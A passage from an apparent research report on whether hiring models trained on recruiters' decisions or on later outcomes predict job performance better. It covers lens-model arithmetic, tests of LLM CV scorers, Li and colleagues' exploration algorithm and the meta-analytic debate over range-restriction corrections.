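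These averages can't be applied directly to hiring. Four in five of the tasks came from laboratories, many used only two or three cues, and the outcomes were far more predictable (Re = .79) than job performance. The researchers also calculated the models' validity as G × Re instead of testing each model on new cases. Their results by type of task are a better guide to what to expect from recruiters.

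| Tasks | Average gain from replacing the judge with a model | C |
|---|---|---|
| Novice judges | .11 | .03 |
| Judges with some training | .05 | .09 |
| Expert judges | .01 | .17 |
| Laboratory studies | .10 | .04 |
| Field studies | .06 | .09 |
| Judges received the cues ready-made | .10 | .03 |
| Judges had to work out the cues themselves | .05 | .13 |

The gain almost disappeared for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experts bring in knowledge that a weighted sum can't capture. The C of .17 fits that explanation, but only 27 of the 259 tasks involved experts. Experts' overall validity was no higher than novices', because their tasks were somewhat less predictable and their weights matched the outcome less well.

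Karelaia and Hogarth also found that the model's advantage grows when the outcome is more predictable and the judge less consistent, in line with Camerer's 1981 findings. Recruiters who spend half a minute on a résumé are probably inconsistent, which favors the model. But facts in an application predict job performance poorly, and this low Re limits how much any formula can gain from them. An experienced recruiter who phones candidates is closer to the expert rows of the table, while one who screens a fixed set of fields does work more like the laboratory tasks.

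### Consistent weights against hiring assessors

*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) provides the most direct evidence from hiring. It uses old records from an international consulting firm that assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial services company and a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates and training in this kind of work assessed the candidates through interviews, group discussions, an in-tray exercise and tests of personality and cognitive ability. They rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, then combined these in their heads into one overall rating. The study used supervisors' ratings of job performance as the criterion.

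Yu and Kuncel kept the seven ratings and replaced only that last step. In one simulation, a computer drew seven random positive weights, applied the same seven to every candidate and correlated the totals with performance. It repeated this 10,000 times. In a second simulation, it drew new weights for each candidate, to imitate a judge with no stable policy. They also tried equal weights, which amounts to adding up the seven ratings, and the weights that best predict performance.

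| | Financial services (231 candidates) | Food retailer, 1980–88 (195) | Food retailer, 1989–99 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Random weights, same for all (average) | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Optimal weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |
| Share of the 10,000 consistent random formulas that beat the psychologists | 77% | 100% | 100% |

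At the food retailer, formulas that applied the same random weights to every candidate had roughly twice the validity of the psychologists' overall ratings, and all 10,000 formulas beat the psychologists. The psychologists' ratings were about as accurate as formulas whose weights changed at random from one candidate to the next. At the financial services company, the psychologists were much more accurate than the formulas with changing weights, and consistent random weights raised validity by only .01 over the psychologists' ratings. Yu and Kuncel could not explain why the companies differed.

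This is good evidence that psychologists lose accuracy when they combine ratings in their heads. It is weaker evidence for decision-trained models, because Yu and Kuncel tested random weights and never fitted a formula to the psychologists' overall ratings. In the five older studies, models of judges performed about as well as random weights, which suggests that a model of these psychologists might have too. The validities of the optimal weights are probably too high, because the researchers fitted and tested the weights on the same candidates. In the Illinois study, the validity of the best weights fell from .69 to .57 when researchers tried them on new cases. Equal weights don't have this problem because they involve no fitting.

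The data also don't show that individual psychologists were inconsistent. Each assessed only about nine to 14 candidates on average, too few for Yu and Kuncel to study anyone separately. If some psychologists were more generous than others, the pooled ratings would look inconsistent even if each person had a steady standard. A formula that treats all candidates alike removes variation both within and between psychologists, so the employer gains either way, but training one recruiter to be more consistent would fix only the variation in that recruiter's own judgments.

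The formulas that beat the psychologists all used the psychologists' own ratings of leadership, judgment and other qualities, which took interviews and exercises to produce. Dawes gives a similar example from medicine. In Einhorn (1972), expert doctors described features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had coded did.

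In résumé screening, software has to extract the facts from the text, without an assessor first turning each résumé into seven careful ratings. If the software misreads the text, applying a formula consistently won't correct the errors. The gain in these studies comes from better ways of combining information that people had already organized, so it may shrink when a model works from raw résumés.

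### Where the gain stops

A model of the recruiters can't do better than G × Re, which is .24 in the earlier example, no matter how many decisions the developer collects. The developer has to improve the weights to get closer to .40, and the recruiters' decisions contain no information about which of their weights are wrong. The employer has to collect better facts about applicants to get past .40.

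Even below that ceiling, the model adds little accuracy if recruiters are already highly consistent, because there is little noise to remove. With Rs at .95 instead of .8, dividing .19 by .95 gives .20, and the model would hardly be worth building for accuracy alone, though it might still save the recruiters' time.

### Software that scores the same CV differently

The gain depends entirely on the model giving the same CV the same score every time. If scores vary between runs, the model's validity falls by the same rule that lowers the recruiters'. Its validity is multiplied by the square root of the correlation between two scorings of the same set of CVs. If two runs correlate .64, the multiplier is .80, and the model's validity drops from .24 back to .19, so the employer gains no accuracy by replacing the recruiter.

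In January and February 2026, staff at the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial products, Manatal and Talenteria. They opened free trial accounts as an employer, posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and applied to each with the same CV. Both products gave identical applications different scores (*Humanless Resources*, 2026).

On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate got an interview. Talenteria lets an employer sort applicants automatically by their score out of ten. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the testers set it to reject scores below 6, send scores from 6 to 9 to interview, and move anything higher to the offer pile. Identical CVs received scores on both sides of the cut-off between rejection and interview. With these settings, a small fluctuation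 can change the outcome for a candidate scoring around 6, but not for one scoring around 3.

The testers used one real candidate for each role. Their results show that the scores vary, but the loss of validity depends on how large that variation is compared with the differences between real applicants, which would take many different CVs to measure. Neither test involved a model known to have learned from an employer's past decisions. Talenteria (2026) replied that its scorer had run on GPT-4-generation OpenAI models, with broad default criteria such as skills and education.

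Talenteria accepted that its scores "may involve some variability" and said that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. They do, but a model is supposed to be more consistent than people. The company has since moved to GPT-5 models, which score applicants against specific requirements taken from the job description, and recruiters can now override the score. More specific criteria should leave less room for variation, but Privacy International ran its tests before the change.

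A company can easily remove some of this noise by running the same CV through a program several times and averaging the scores, as Goldberg averaged his psychologists' judgments. If single runs correlate .64 with each other, averaging four of them would bring the example model back up from .19 to about .22. A model that scores fixed fields with fixed weights needs no averaging.

Averaging does not remove errors that the program makes every time. Privacy International also submitted CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement. Both products tended to score these CVs above the human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT CVs left out the names of the candidates' employers and universities. Talenteria replied that a CV tailored to the advertisement may look better aligned because it contains more matching terms. In the lens model, this is a problem with the weights, so it lowers G,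 and a perfectly consistent program would repeat it for every applicant.

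## The view that models should learn from what happened after the decision

A model trained on a recruiter's past decisions can apply the recruiter's preferences more consistently than the recruiter does, but those decisions contain no information about which preferences are mistaken. Records of what happened afterward do contain that information, so supporters of outcome-trained models want the model to learn from how well each choice turned out, not from the choice itself.

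The recruiters invite 8% of rowers and 5% of similar applicants who don't row. If the company then hires 6% of the rowers it interviews and 10% of the others, a model trained on the recruiters' decisions gives rowing a positive weight, while a model trained on the interview results gives it a negative one. The recruiters ignore call-center experience, but if the few call-center workers who reach an interview do unusually well there, a model trained on interview results can learn to favor them. It can only learn this if the recruiters invite some of them.

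*Hiring as Exploration*, by Li and colleagues, centers on the distinction between a recruiter's decision to interview someone (I) and whether the company would hire that person after an interview (Y). Every applicant has a Y in principle, but the company observes it only for those it interviews. Li and colleagues reject two labels that they describe as common: the interview decision itself, and a hire label that counts everyone without an interview as a failure. They argue that both "conflate a recruiter's decision I with the quality of that decision Y."

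### Two models from the same files

The company in the study hires for four kinds of work: business analysis, data analysis, data science and financial analysis. Every job required a bachelor's degree, and about two thirds of applicants had a higher one. Li and colleagues started with 258,527 applications and removed duplicates and those for campus recruiting, temporary jobs and canceled openings, which left the 88,666. They turned each application into 106 inputs, such as the subject of the degree, the rank and region of the university, work at another large company, a referral from an employee, race and gender.

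They trained their models on the 48,719 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, of whom recruiters interviewed 2,617. They tested the models on the 39,947 who applied between January 2018 and April 2019, of whom recruiters interviewed 2,275. Splitting the data by date copies what an employer would do, since employers have to use old records to judge new applicants.

The two most relevant models both use the weighted-sum method from the first section. The interview model learned from all the applicants and predicts whether a recruiter would invite someone, so it is decision-trained. The hiring model learned only from interviewees and predicts whether the company would hire them. Since the company hired only about one interviewee in ten, a model could be right about 90% of the time by predicting failure for everybody. To prevent this, Li and colleagues trained the hiring model on equal numbers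 of successes and failures, which left only about 600 people to learn from.

The interview model had an AUC of .77 at telling interviewed applicants from rejected ones (.5 is chance). The hiring model's AUC was .64 at telling hired interviewees from unsuccessful ones, and a more flexible version reached .67. The interview model's higher AUC measures only its agreement with recruiters. The hiring model's task is also harder, because it ranks people who have all passed the recruiters' screen and must predict from a few résumé fields how they will do in several hours of interviews.

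A fairer test gives both models the same task. Li and colleagues used each model to score the interviewees from the test period, then supposed that it had selected the top-scoring quarter, half or three quarters of them. The table shows how often the company actually hired the people whom only one model selected.

| Share of interviewees each model picks | Hired, among people only the interview model picked | Hired, among people only the hiring model picked |
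|---|---|---|
| Top 25% | 6.8% | 17.8% |
| Top 50% | 7.5% | 16.7% |
| Top 75% | 4.7% | 18.7% |

The hiring model's picks got the job two to four times as often. The interview model's scores had almost no relationship with hiring, and applicants with higher scores were hired slightly less often.

This counts against the claim that a model of the recruiter improves on the recruiter. In lens model terms, consistency adds nothing if G, the quality of the weights, is close to zero, as it seems to have been among these interviewees. But applicants who got an interview despite weak recorded characteristics may have had strengths missing from the data. If so, low scorers would do well in interviews because recruiters had chosen them carefully, and the interview model could look useless among interviewees but be quite good across all applicants. Li and colleagues raise a similar worry, that recruiters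 may add value by removing the weakest applicants before anyone can observe them, and they tried two ways to address it.

### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The first method is reweighting, or inverse propensity weighting. It takes the applicants an algorithm would pick and uses those who were interviewed to stand in for similar ones whom recruiters rejected.

Suppose an algorithm would interview 100 economics graduates and 100 theater graduates. Recruiters actually interviewed 20 of the economics graduates, and the company hired two of them. They interviewed four of the theater graduates, and the company hired one. Each interviewed economics graduate represents five of the algorithm's picks, and each interviewed theater graduate represents 25. The estimated number of hires is therefore 2 × 5 + 1 × 25 = 35, or 17.5% of the algorithm's 200 picks. In the real study, the interview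 model estimates the chance that recruiters would have interviewed each person, and that person's weight is one divided by that chance.

By this method, the company would have hired 32% of the people the hiring model picked, compared with 10% of those the recruiters picked. The figure was 27% for a second algorithm, which deliberately takes chances on unfamiliar applicants.

These estimates depend on two conditions. First, the algorithm must not pick anyone whom the recruiters had no chance of interviewing, and Li and colleagues found no such picks. Second, rejected applicants would have to have done as well as interviewees with the same recorded characteristics. Among the theater graduates, for example, one successful person accounts for 25 of the 35 estimated hires. If the recruiters had spotted something special in that person, the other 24 applicants whom that person represents would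 not have done nearly as well.

### Strict and lenient screeners

The second method uses the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters, who differ in how many applicants they pass. Li and colleagues looked at the 54 recruiters who had each screened more than 50 applications. After adjusting for job type, level and location, they found that a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th.

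Because the assignment is random, strict and lenient recruiters see equally good applicants. A lenient recruiter also interviews people whom a strict one would have turned down. If recruiters can tell good applicants from bad, those extra people should be weaker, and the company should hire a smaller share of a lenient recruiter's interviewees.

The hire rate was about the same for strict and lenient recruiters, and if anything slightly higher for the lenient ones. The pattern was similar whether or not Li and colleagues adjusted for the applicants' recorded characteristics, so strict recruiters seem to have gained no advantage from the recorded facts or from anything else they noticed. This makes the innocent explanation for the interview model's poor results less likely and supports the assumption behind the reweighting.

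But the test only compares people near the borderline, whom some recruiters would accept and others would reject. It can't show how applicants whom every recruiter would reject might have done in an interview, and the reweighting gives the most weight to the types of applicant recruiters rarely pick.

Li and colleagues also used the random assignment to test whether the algorithms help in borderline cases. They estimated the hire rate for people who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter, and compared the rate for people in the top half of each model's scores with the rate for people in the bottom half.

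| Borderline interviewees | Low scorers hired | High scorers hired |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by the hiring model | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Scored by the exploration algorithm | 6.3% | 8.5% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but they are much smaller than the tripling estimated by reweighting. They are also about the size of their margins of error, so they could be due to chance. With job offers as the outcome instead of hires, the gap for the hiring model's approach was wider (18.3% against 11.1%) and less likely to be due to chance.

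The two estimates do not contradict each other, because they concern different people. Reweighting estimates the hire rate for roughly the top 5% of all applicants as ranked by the algorithm, while "high scorers" here means anyone who scored in the upper half and was also a borderline case for the recruiters. The borderline comparison is more reliable, since it relies on random assignment rather than on an assumption about people nobody interviewed. It suggests that an employer would gain something by using the hiring model in close cases, but the size of the gain from letting the model do all the screening remains uncertain.

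### A bonus for unfamiliar candidates

Selective labels can also perpetuate themselves. If recruiters rarely interview theater graduates, a model trained on outcomes will usually pass them over too, so it never gets more evidence about them.

Statisticians call this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means picking whoever looks best on current evidence, and exploration means sometimes picking people in order to learn. Li and colleagues wrote an exploration algorithm that scores each applicant as follows:

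score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants unlike those in the training data. With a single characteristic, it equals the applicant's distance from the training-data average, divided by the square root of the sum of everyone's squared distances from that average in the training data. With 106 inputs, the formula uses a matrix that also accounts for correlations between inputs. The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence interval, so the algorithm ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances.

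If the training data cover 1,000 interviewees, 50 of them with theater degrees, the average value of "theater degree" is .05, and a theater graduate is .95 away from it. The total squared distance is 1,000 × .05 × .95 = 47.5. After multiplying by 1.96, the theater graduate's bonus is 1.96 × .95 ÷ √47.5 = .27, while everyone else gets .01. If the model gives a theater graduate a 10% chance of being hired and an economist a 30% chance, the theater graduate scores higher, .37 to .31. With 10,000 interviewees, including 500 theater graduates, the bonus falls to .09 and the economist scores higher. The algorithm gives people with unfamiliar backgrounds a chance early on, then relies more on how they did as data accumulate.

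Li and colleagues ran the exploration algorithm and the hiring model through the test period in rounds of 100 applicants, adding new results to the training data after each round. They could add results only for applicants whom recruiters had interviewed, so both learned more slowly than they would have in live use.

| Who picks the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired, actual or estimated |
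|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Hiring model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploration algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Training on outcomes did not protect Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up about 13% of the pool. The hiring model would have interviewed fewer than half as many of them as the recruiters did. It learned from a history in which under 5% of the people hired were Black or Hispanic. The exploration algorithm began with the same predictions and history, but its bonus raised the Black and Hispanic share of interviews well above the recruiters'. This seems to have led to slightly fewer hires. The difference may have been temporary, since the two algorithms' estimated hire rates were the same by the end of the period.

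These models used race and gender as inputs, and American employers who treat applicants differently by race or gender risk breaking discrimination law. When Li and colleagues removed both inputs from the exploration algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share of its picks fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the estimated hire rate dropped slightly. They also tried a quota that made the hiring model's picks match the mix of the applicant pool, and the estimated hire rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They think this happened because applications arrive continuously, so a quota for every 100 applicants forces the model to take people from a group in weeks when its applicants are weak and limits how many it can take when they are strong.

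Exploration is meant to improve an algorithm's choices as it learns, but Li and colleagues saw no clear sign of either algorithm learning during the 16 months, so they simulated a case in which the prospects of Black applicants improved through 2018 until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploration algorithm detected the change quickly, while the hiring model, which rarely picked Black applicants, took much longer. In simulations where a group's prospects got worse, the exploration algorithm sharply cut the number it picked. Exploration is therefore a way to learn about a group and would not guarantee it any particular share of interviews.

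### A hire is another human decision

Everything so far treats a hire as the measure of a good interview decision. But the people who decide whom to hire may share the recruiters' tastes. If they also like rowers, they will hire more of them, and the label will make the recruiters' mistake look correct. The company's interviewers also grade candidates on "cultural fit", where one would expect a taste for rowers to show up. Li and colleagues accept this and present their results as a test of whether algorithms can improve the company's decisions by its own standards, since they had no truly objective measure of quality.

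The hire label also depends on whether the candidate accepts the offer. About 1.1% of applicants received an offer and only 0.6% took a job, so nearly half of the offers did not lead to a hire. A model trained on hires will learn partly who is likely to accept, and the strongest candidates may be the least likely to, because they have other offers. Li and colleagues got similar results when they used offers as the label, and the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell even further, to less than 2% under the model that did not explore.

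A model trained on interviewers' verdicts won't necessarily predict performance well. Interviewers know far more about a candidate than a recruiter who has read a few fields, but much of what they know isn't in the application. The validity figures from earlier in the report allow a rough check. If the company hires its favorite tenth of interviewees, an AUC of .64 corresponds to a correlation of about .25 between the model's score and the interviewers' opinion. If we assume that opinion has a validity of .42, the figure for structured interviews, and that the score predicts performance only through that opinion, the model's validity would be .25 × .42, or about .11. The same reasoning gave .15 for a model that closely copies weak recruiters.

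That calculation is unfavorable to the hiring model because it covers only interviewees, who are more alike than applicants in general, and because it assumes that the score is related to performance only through the interviewers. The recruiters' .19 may also be too high for this company, since their choices had little to do with who got hired. Still, the calculation shows that replacing a poor judge with a better one is not enough, because the model must also be able to predict the better judge's decisions from the application.

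Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data, too few to train a model. Instead, they checked whether the scores from their existing models were related to how people did after joining, using the usable data on ratings for 180 people and on promotions for 233. The table gives the estimated effect of each score, with its standard error in brackets.

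| Score | Top performance rating | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Interview model | −.28 (.12) | −.10 (.08) |
| Hiring model | .08 (.10) | .08 (.06) |
| Model trained on offers | .17 (.08) | −.02 (.05) |
| Exploration algorithm, trained on hires | .04 (.11) | .16 (.06) |
| Exploration algorithm, trained on offers | .16 (.09) | −.02 (.06) |

People the interview model scored highly were significantly less likely, in the statistical sense, to get the top rating. The link with promotion was also negative, but it could easily be due to chance. For the models trained on later outcomes, the links were mostly positive, but only two were statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

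This is the closest the study comes to comparing a decision-trained model with an outcome-trained one on actual work, and the result favors the outcome-trained one. But the evidence is thin, because only 13% of workers got the top rating and the ratings column therefore depends on roughly 23 people. Selection alone could also produce the negative sign. Applicants who scored poorly on the interview model had to impress the recruiter, and then the interviewers, in some way the data don't record, so those who were hired may have been unusually good. Ratings are also people's opinions and have their own flaws. The safest reading is that recruiters were not giving up likely hires in exchange for people who would do better once employed. If they had been, the interview model's score should have been positively related to performance.

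### Questionnaires scored against real outcomes

For decades, personnel psychologists have used biodata questionnaires to compare scoring rules built by experts with rules built from outcomes. These questionnaires ask about an applicant's past, such as schooling, earlier jobs and activities, and a "key" turns the answers into a score. Researchers build an empirical key by giving the questionnaire to workers whose performance is known and weighting each answer by how well it predicts that performance. For a rational key, experts decide which answers should count based on their understanding of the job.

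*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the average operational validity of biodata at .38 when it is empirically keyed and .22 when it is rationally keyed. An employer that hired the top 10% of applicants would gain .67 of a standard deviation in performance with empirical keys and .39 with rational keys. The advantage of empirical keys looks fairly dependable. Their validity varies from one setting to another, but it should exceed .26, which is above the average for rational keys, in about nine settings out of ten.

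This is good evidence for training on outcomes, with some reservations. The averages pool different questionnaires and jobs, so the gap may not come entirely from the keying. A rational key is also closer to Dawes's shortcut of asking the experts directly than to a decision-trained model, and experts who think carefully about a job may do better than recruiters who spend half a minute on each résumé. Finally, researchers write biodata questions to predict performance, but applicants don't write résumés for that purpose.

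An empirical key built at one organization may pick up patterns that hold only there, and outcome-trained hiring models share this weakness. To avoid it, Rothstein and co-authors (1990) selected and keyed their questions on samples from several organizations and kept only those that worked across them. They then tested the final key on about 11,000 first-line supervisors in 79 organizations. Pooling data this way could help employers that hire too few people to train their own model, as long as their jobs are similar enough.

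What a model learns also depends on which outcome it is trained to predict. In two field studies, *Applying theory to the black box* found that the correlations between empirically keyed scores and other measures of the person varied with the criterion used to build the key and with how similar the new setting was to the original one. A model trained on sales and another trained on length of service will probably favor different people, even if both use the same application form.

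### Teachers and insurance agents

Outcome training is most practical where one employer, such as a school district, hires many people into the same job and measures how they do. *Using Machine Learning to Translate Applicant Work History Into Predictors of Performance* (Sajjadiani, Sojourner and colleagues, 2019) uses applications to teach in the Minneapolis public schools and tracks how the people hired did as teachers. According to the University of Minnesota, where the team did the work, there were 16,071 outside applicants between 2007 and 2013. The district hired 2,225 of them, more than seven times as many people as Li and colleagues had performance ratings for.

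Sajjadiani and colleagues did not let a program search the application forms for any pattern that predicted good teaching. They used machine learning to turn the applicants' own words into three measures that earlier research on careers suggested would matter:

- how closely the skills needed in past jobs matched those needed for teaching, using the US Labor Department's database of occupations
- how long the applicant had stayed in past jobs, compared with what is normal in those occupations
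- why the applicant had left, for example because of a dismissal, to escape a bad job or to take a better one

They then checked these measures against how effective the teachers were and how long they stayed. Applicants with more relevant experience tended to be more effective. Those who had left earlier jobs sooner than usual tended to perform worse and to leave sooner again, while those who had moved on to seek something better did better on every outcome. But applicants who had already been teachers did no better, on the whole, than those from similar jobs. A recruiter could easily assume that former teachers would do better, and a model trained on the recruiter's decisions would repeat the error.

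A practical advantage of this approach is that the district can see why an applicant scored well. A manager can dispute "left previous jobs unusually quickly" more easily than a weight on the word "captained". The drawback is that the model can't find patterns in anything the researchers did not think to measure.

Selective labels affect this study too. The district has results only for the 14% of applicants it hired, and schools may have hired people without teaching experience only when something else about them stood out. If so, teaching experience would look less useful among the people hired than it is among all applicants.

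A more recent study, *Decision Traces* (Shafiq, 2026), uses sales as the label, which is harder to dispute. It matched the records of 10,765 insurance agents at a large American insurer to whether they reached a sales milestone. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the 3,597 skills common enough to test was a significant predictor of success. Agents with insurance experience reached the milestone less often than those without it (28.0% against 33.7%). Shafiq works for a company that sells a rival way of scoring applicants, and managers may well have been more selective with applicants who had never sold insurance, which could explain that gap. But if the words on a résumé really do contain so little about later sales, a better label can't help a résumé model much.

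## How well recruiters' judgments predict job performance

Both forecasts depend on the recruiters' validity, which is multiplied by their consistency in the copying view and divided by it in the rival view. The .19 used so far is the average for unstructured interviews, but until 2022 most personnel psychologists would have used .38. With a consistency of .8, using .38 instead of .19 raises the model's validity from .15 to .30 if it copies the recruiters, and from .24 to .48 if it improves on them.

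The .38 comes from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of 85 years of research on hiring methods. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated most of the summary's figures, and a year later Sackett and colleagues compared the old and new ones. The table gives four of them. All are operational validities, which are corrected for unreliable performance ratings.

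| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Standard deviation between settings | Value that nine settings in ten should exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .19 | .18 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .14 | .13 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | .16 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | .11 | −.07 |

Validity varies widely around these averages. For unstructured interviews, it ranges from −.01 to about .39 across the middle 80% of settings, so one employer's interviewers may predict performance nearly as well as a typical structured interview, while another's may do no better than chance. If a company's recruiters have a validity of .39, even a model that only copies them has a validity of about .31, but if theirs is zero, a consistent model of them also has zero validity. A developer who trains a model on one company's decisions rarely knows how well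 that company's recruiters predict performance.

Sackett and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spread. The same label can cover very different practices, some employers take more care than others, and supervisors who rate "overall performance" may mean different things by it. The evidence on unstructured interviews is also limited. The .19 figure averages 32 study results covering about 3,100 people, while the structured figure averages 105 results covering about 7,900.

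### Range restriction

The interview figures dropped mainly because Sackett's group largely removed a statistical correction that Schmidt and Hunter had applied. The correction adjusts for range restriction, the narrowing of scores among people an employer has already selected.

Suppose an insurer tests all its applicants and hires mainly the high scorers. The applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, while the hires' scores have a standard deviation of only 10.5. The hires' performance also depends on their training, supervisors and luck, which vary as much as they would if the insurer hired everyone. Differences in test scores therefore account for a smaller share of the differences in performance, and the correlation between score and performance is lower among hires than it would be among all applicants. The test is still just as useful for choosing between applicants.

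The standard correction is:

corrected validity = r × U ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the hires, and U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the hires'. The insurer's U is 15 ÷ 10.5 = 1.43. If r is .20, the top of the formula is .286 and the bottom is 1.02, so the corrected validity is .28. (Some authors put the ratio the other way up. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter, calls it *u*, which is .70 in this example.)

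The formula follows from a linear relationship between test score and performance. If we measure both in the hires' standard deviations, each extra unit of score goes with r extra units of performance on average, and the part of performance unrelated to the score has a variance of 1 − r². Selecting people on their scores changes neither this relationship nor the scatter around it. Applicants' scores spread U times as widely as hires' scores, so the part of applicants' performance that follows the score has a standard deviation of rU and a variance of r²U². Adding the unrelated part gives a total variance of r²U² + 1 − r². The correlation among applicants is rU divided by the square root of this total.

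Schmidt and Hunter's interview figure shows how much the correction can matter. In the 1994 review they used, interviewers' judgments correlated .21 with performance ratings, across nine study results and 531 people. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised this to .27. Putting .27 and the review's average U of 1.47 into the formula gives .38.

### Why Sackett's group removed most of the corrections

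Researchers test hiring methods in two ways. In a predictive study, they score applicants and later compare the scores with the job performance of those who were hired. In a concurrent study, they score current employees and compare the scores with their performance straight away. Concurrent studies are quicker, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the research is concurrent.

Only predictive studies normally record how widely applicants' scores varied, so researchers took U, the correction factor for range restriction, from the few studies that reported it and applied it to the rest. The 1994 interview review had a U for 14 of its 245 studies. Sackett's group argues that this overcorrects concurrent studies, because the employees in them were hired on some other basis. Their scores on the new test vary less than applicants' scores only to the extent that the test resembles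 whatever the employer used to hire them.

Suppose an employer hires the top 10% of applicants on one measure, and a researcher later gives the hires a test that correlates .5 with that measure among applicants. Hiring the top 10% removes about 83% of the variance in the measure. The test shares a quarter of its variance with the measure (.5²), so it loses 83% of that quarter, or about 21% of its variance. Its standard deviation among the hires is therefore √.79, or .89, of what it was among applicants, and U, the ratio of the applicants' standard deviation to the hires', is only 1.12. Random error in the test makes the loss smaller still, because choosing people on a different measure doesn't narrow that error.

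The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between different hiring methods was .5. Unstructured interviews and cognitive tests, for example, correlate .38. Sackett and colleagues also cite data from 174 American colleges, which made offers to 62% of applicants on average. If the colleges had chosen people on SAT scores alone, U would have been 1.54, but it was 1.2 because they also considered other things.

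Other estimates of U were based on even less evidence. A 2014 review of interviews had no information about how the employees in its concurrent studies had got their jobs. The reviewers assumed that every employer had tested applicants' ability, interviewed the better half and hired the top tenth of those, or 5% overall. For predictive studies, the same review used a U that implies employers hired about half of applicants.

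Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they lacked the data for a sound one, since they thought a small underestimate was better than a large overestimate. SIOP, the American society for work psychologists, summarized the advice as "when in doubt, don't correct." For unstructured interviews, this left an estimate of .27 from the 1994 review. They got .18 from the 2014 review, after correcting only the 26% of its interview studies that were predictive. The average, weighted by the number of people, is .19 because the 2014 review covered almost five times as many.

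Their result doesn't depend much on the other choices they made. Assuming that performance ratings are less reliable would raise the validities by at most .03, and assuming the most range restriction they consider plausible would add at most .04. With both changes, the validity of unstructured interviews would still be only about .26.

### The objections

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, described conditions under which range restriction is large in concurrent studies too. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, called the advice against correcting concurrent studies sweeping. They point out that the spread of hires' scores is typically about .90 of the applicants' spread on personality tests but only about .70 on cognitive tests. They also argue that missing data on applicants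 doesn't mean there was no restriction.

Oh, Mendoza and Le most directly challenge the claim that range restriction differs between predictive and concurrent studies. They point to older reviews that found roughly equal correlations in the two, and take this as a sign that restriction is about equal as well. That inference is shaky because the studies differ in other ways. As Sackett and colleagues note, applicants in predictive studies have more reason than employees in concurrent ones to exaggerate on a personality test and to try hard on a cognitive one. The correlations could therefore be similar even if restriction is not.

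Oh, Mendoza and Le propose estimating the spread of applicants' scores from national test norms and reducing it slightly, because people who apply for the same job are more alike than the workforce as a whole. Sackett found in 1994 that applicants' scores on a cognitive test varied about 10% less than the national norms. Interviews have no national norms, so this method can't be used for recruiters' judgments.

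Another objection is that employers select on ability even without using a test. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that employers consider education and interviews, which both reflect ability, and that people tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. Several weak influences can add up to a strong one, so this is a fair objection to the .31 for cognitive tests. It applies less to interviews, since few people choose a career based on how well they interview.

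In reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) supports correction whenever researchers have the applicant data, but says that the heavily restricted settings critics describe are uncommon. Sackett's group calculates that restriction becomes serious only if the test correlates above .70 with the original basis for hiring and the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* concedes that as the correlation approaches 1, the two kinds of study suffer about equally. Some practitioners also told Sackett's group that they had never matched the older, higher figures in their own companies, which is anecdotal but fits the lower estimates.

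The debate has since turned to the correction formulas. *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection* (Le, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new method meant to overcome a limitation of one of the most accurate existing corrections for cases where people were hired on some basis other than the measure being studied. Even a better formula needs an estimate of how widely the applicants varied, and most studies don't have one.

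For unstructured interviews, the dispute matters less than the gap between .38 and .19 suggests. If Oh and his co-authors are right that range restriction is as severe in concurrent studies as in predictive ones, correcting all the studies from the 2014 review with the U of 1.63 measured in predictive studies gives .27. The studies from the 1994 review stay at .38, and the average weighted by the number of people is about .29. This is well below .38 because the newer studies found weaker correlations even before correction. An employer that hires the top 10% of applicants would gain .51 of a standard deviation in performance if the correlation is .29, and .33 if it is .19.

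### When the recruiter's own judgment decided who got in

Sackett's group focuses mostly on tests that played no part in hiring. Recruiters' judgments nearly always affect who is hired, so an employer that checks those judgments against the performance of the people its recruiters chose has the severe kind of range restriction.

Suppose a recruiter scores every applicant, the scores have a validity of .30, and the employer hires the top 10%. The standard deviation of the hires' scores is then .41 times that of all applicants' scores. Using the formula in reverse, with .41 in place of U, gives a validity among the hires of .30 × .41 ÷ √(1 + .09 × (.17 − 1)) = .13. The table shows the validity the employer would find with other ways of hiring.

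| How the employer chose | Standard deviation of recruiter's scores among hires (applicants = 1) | Correlation with performance among hires |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 | .30 |
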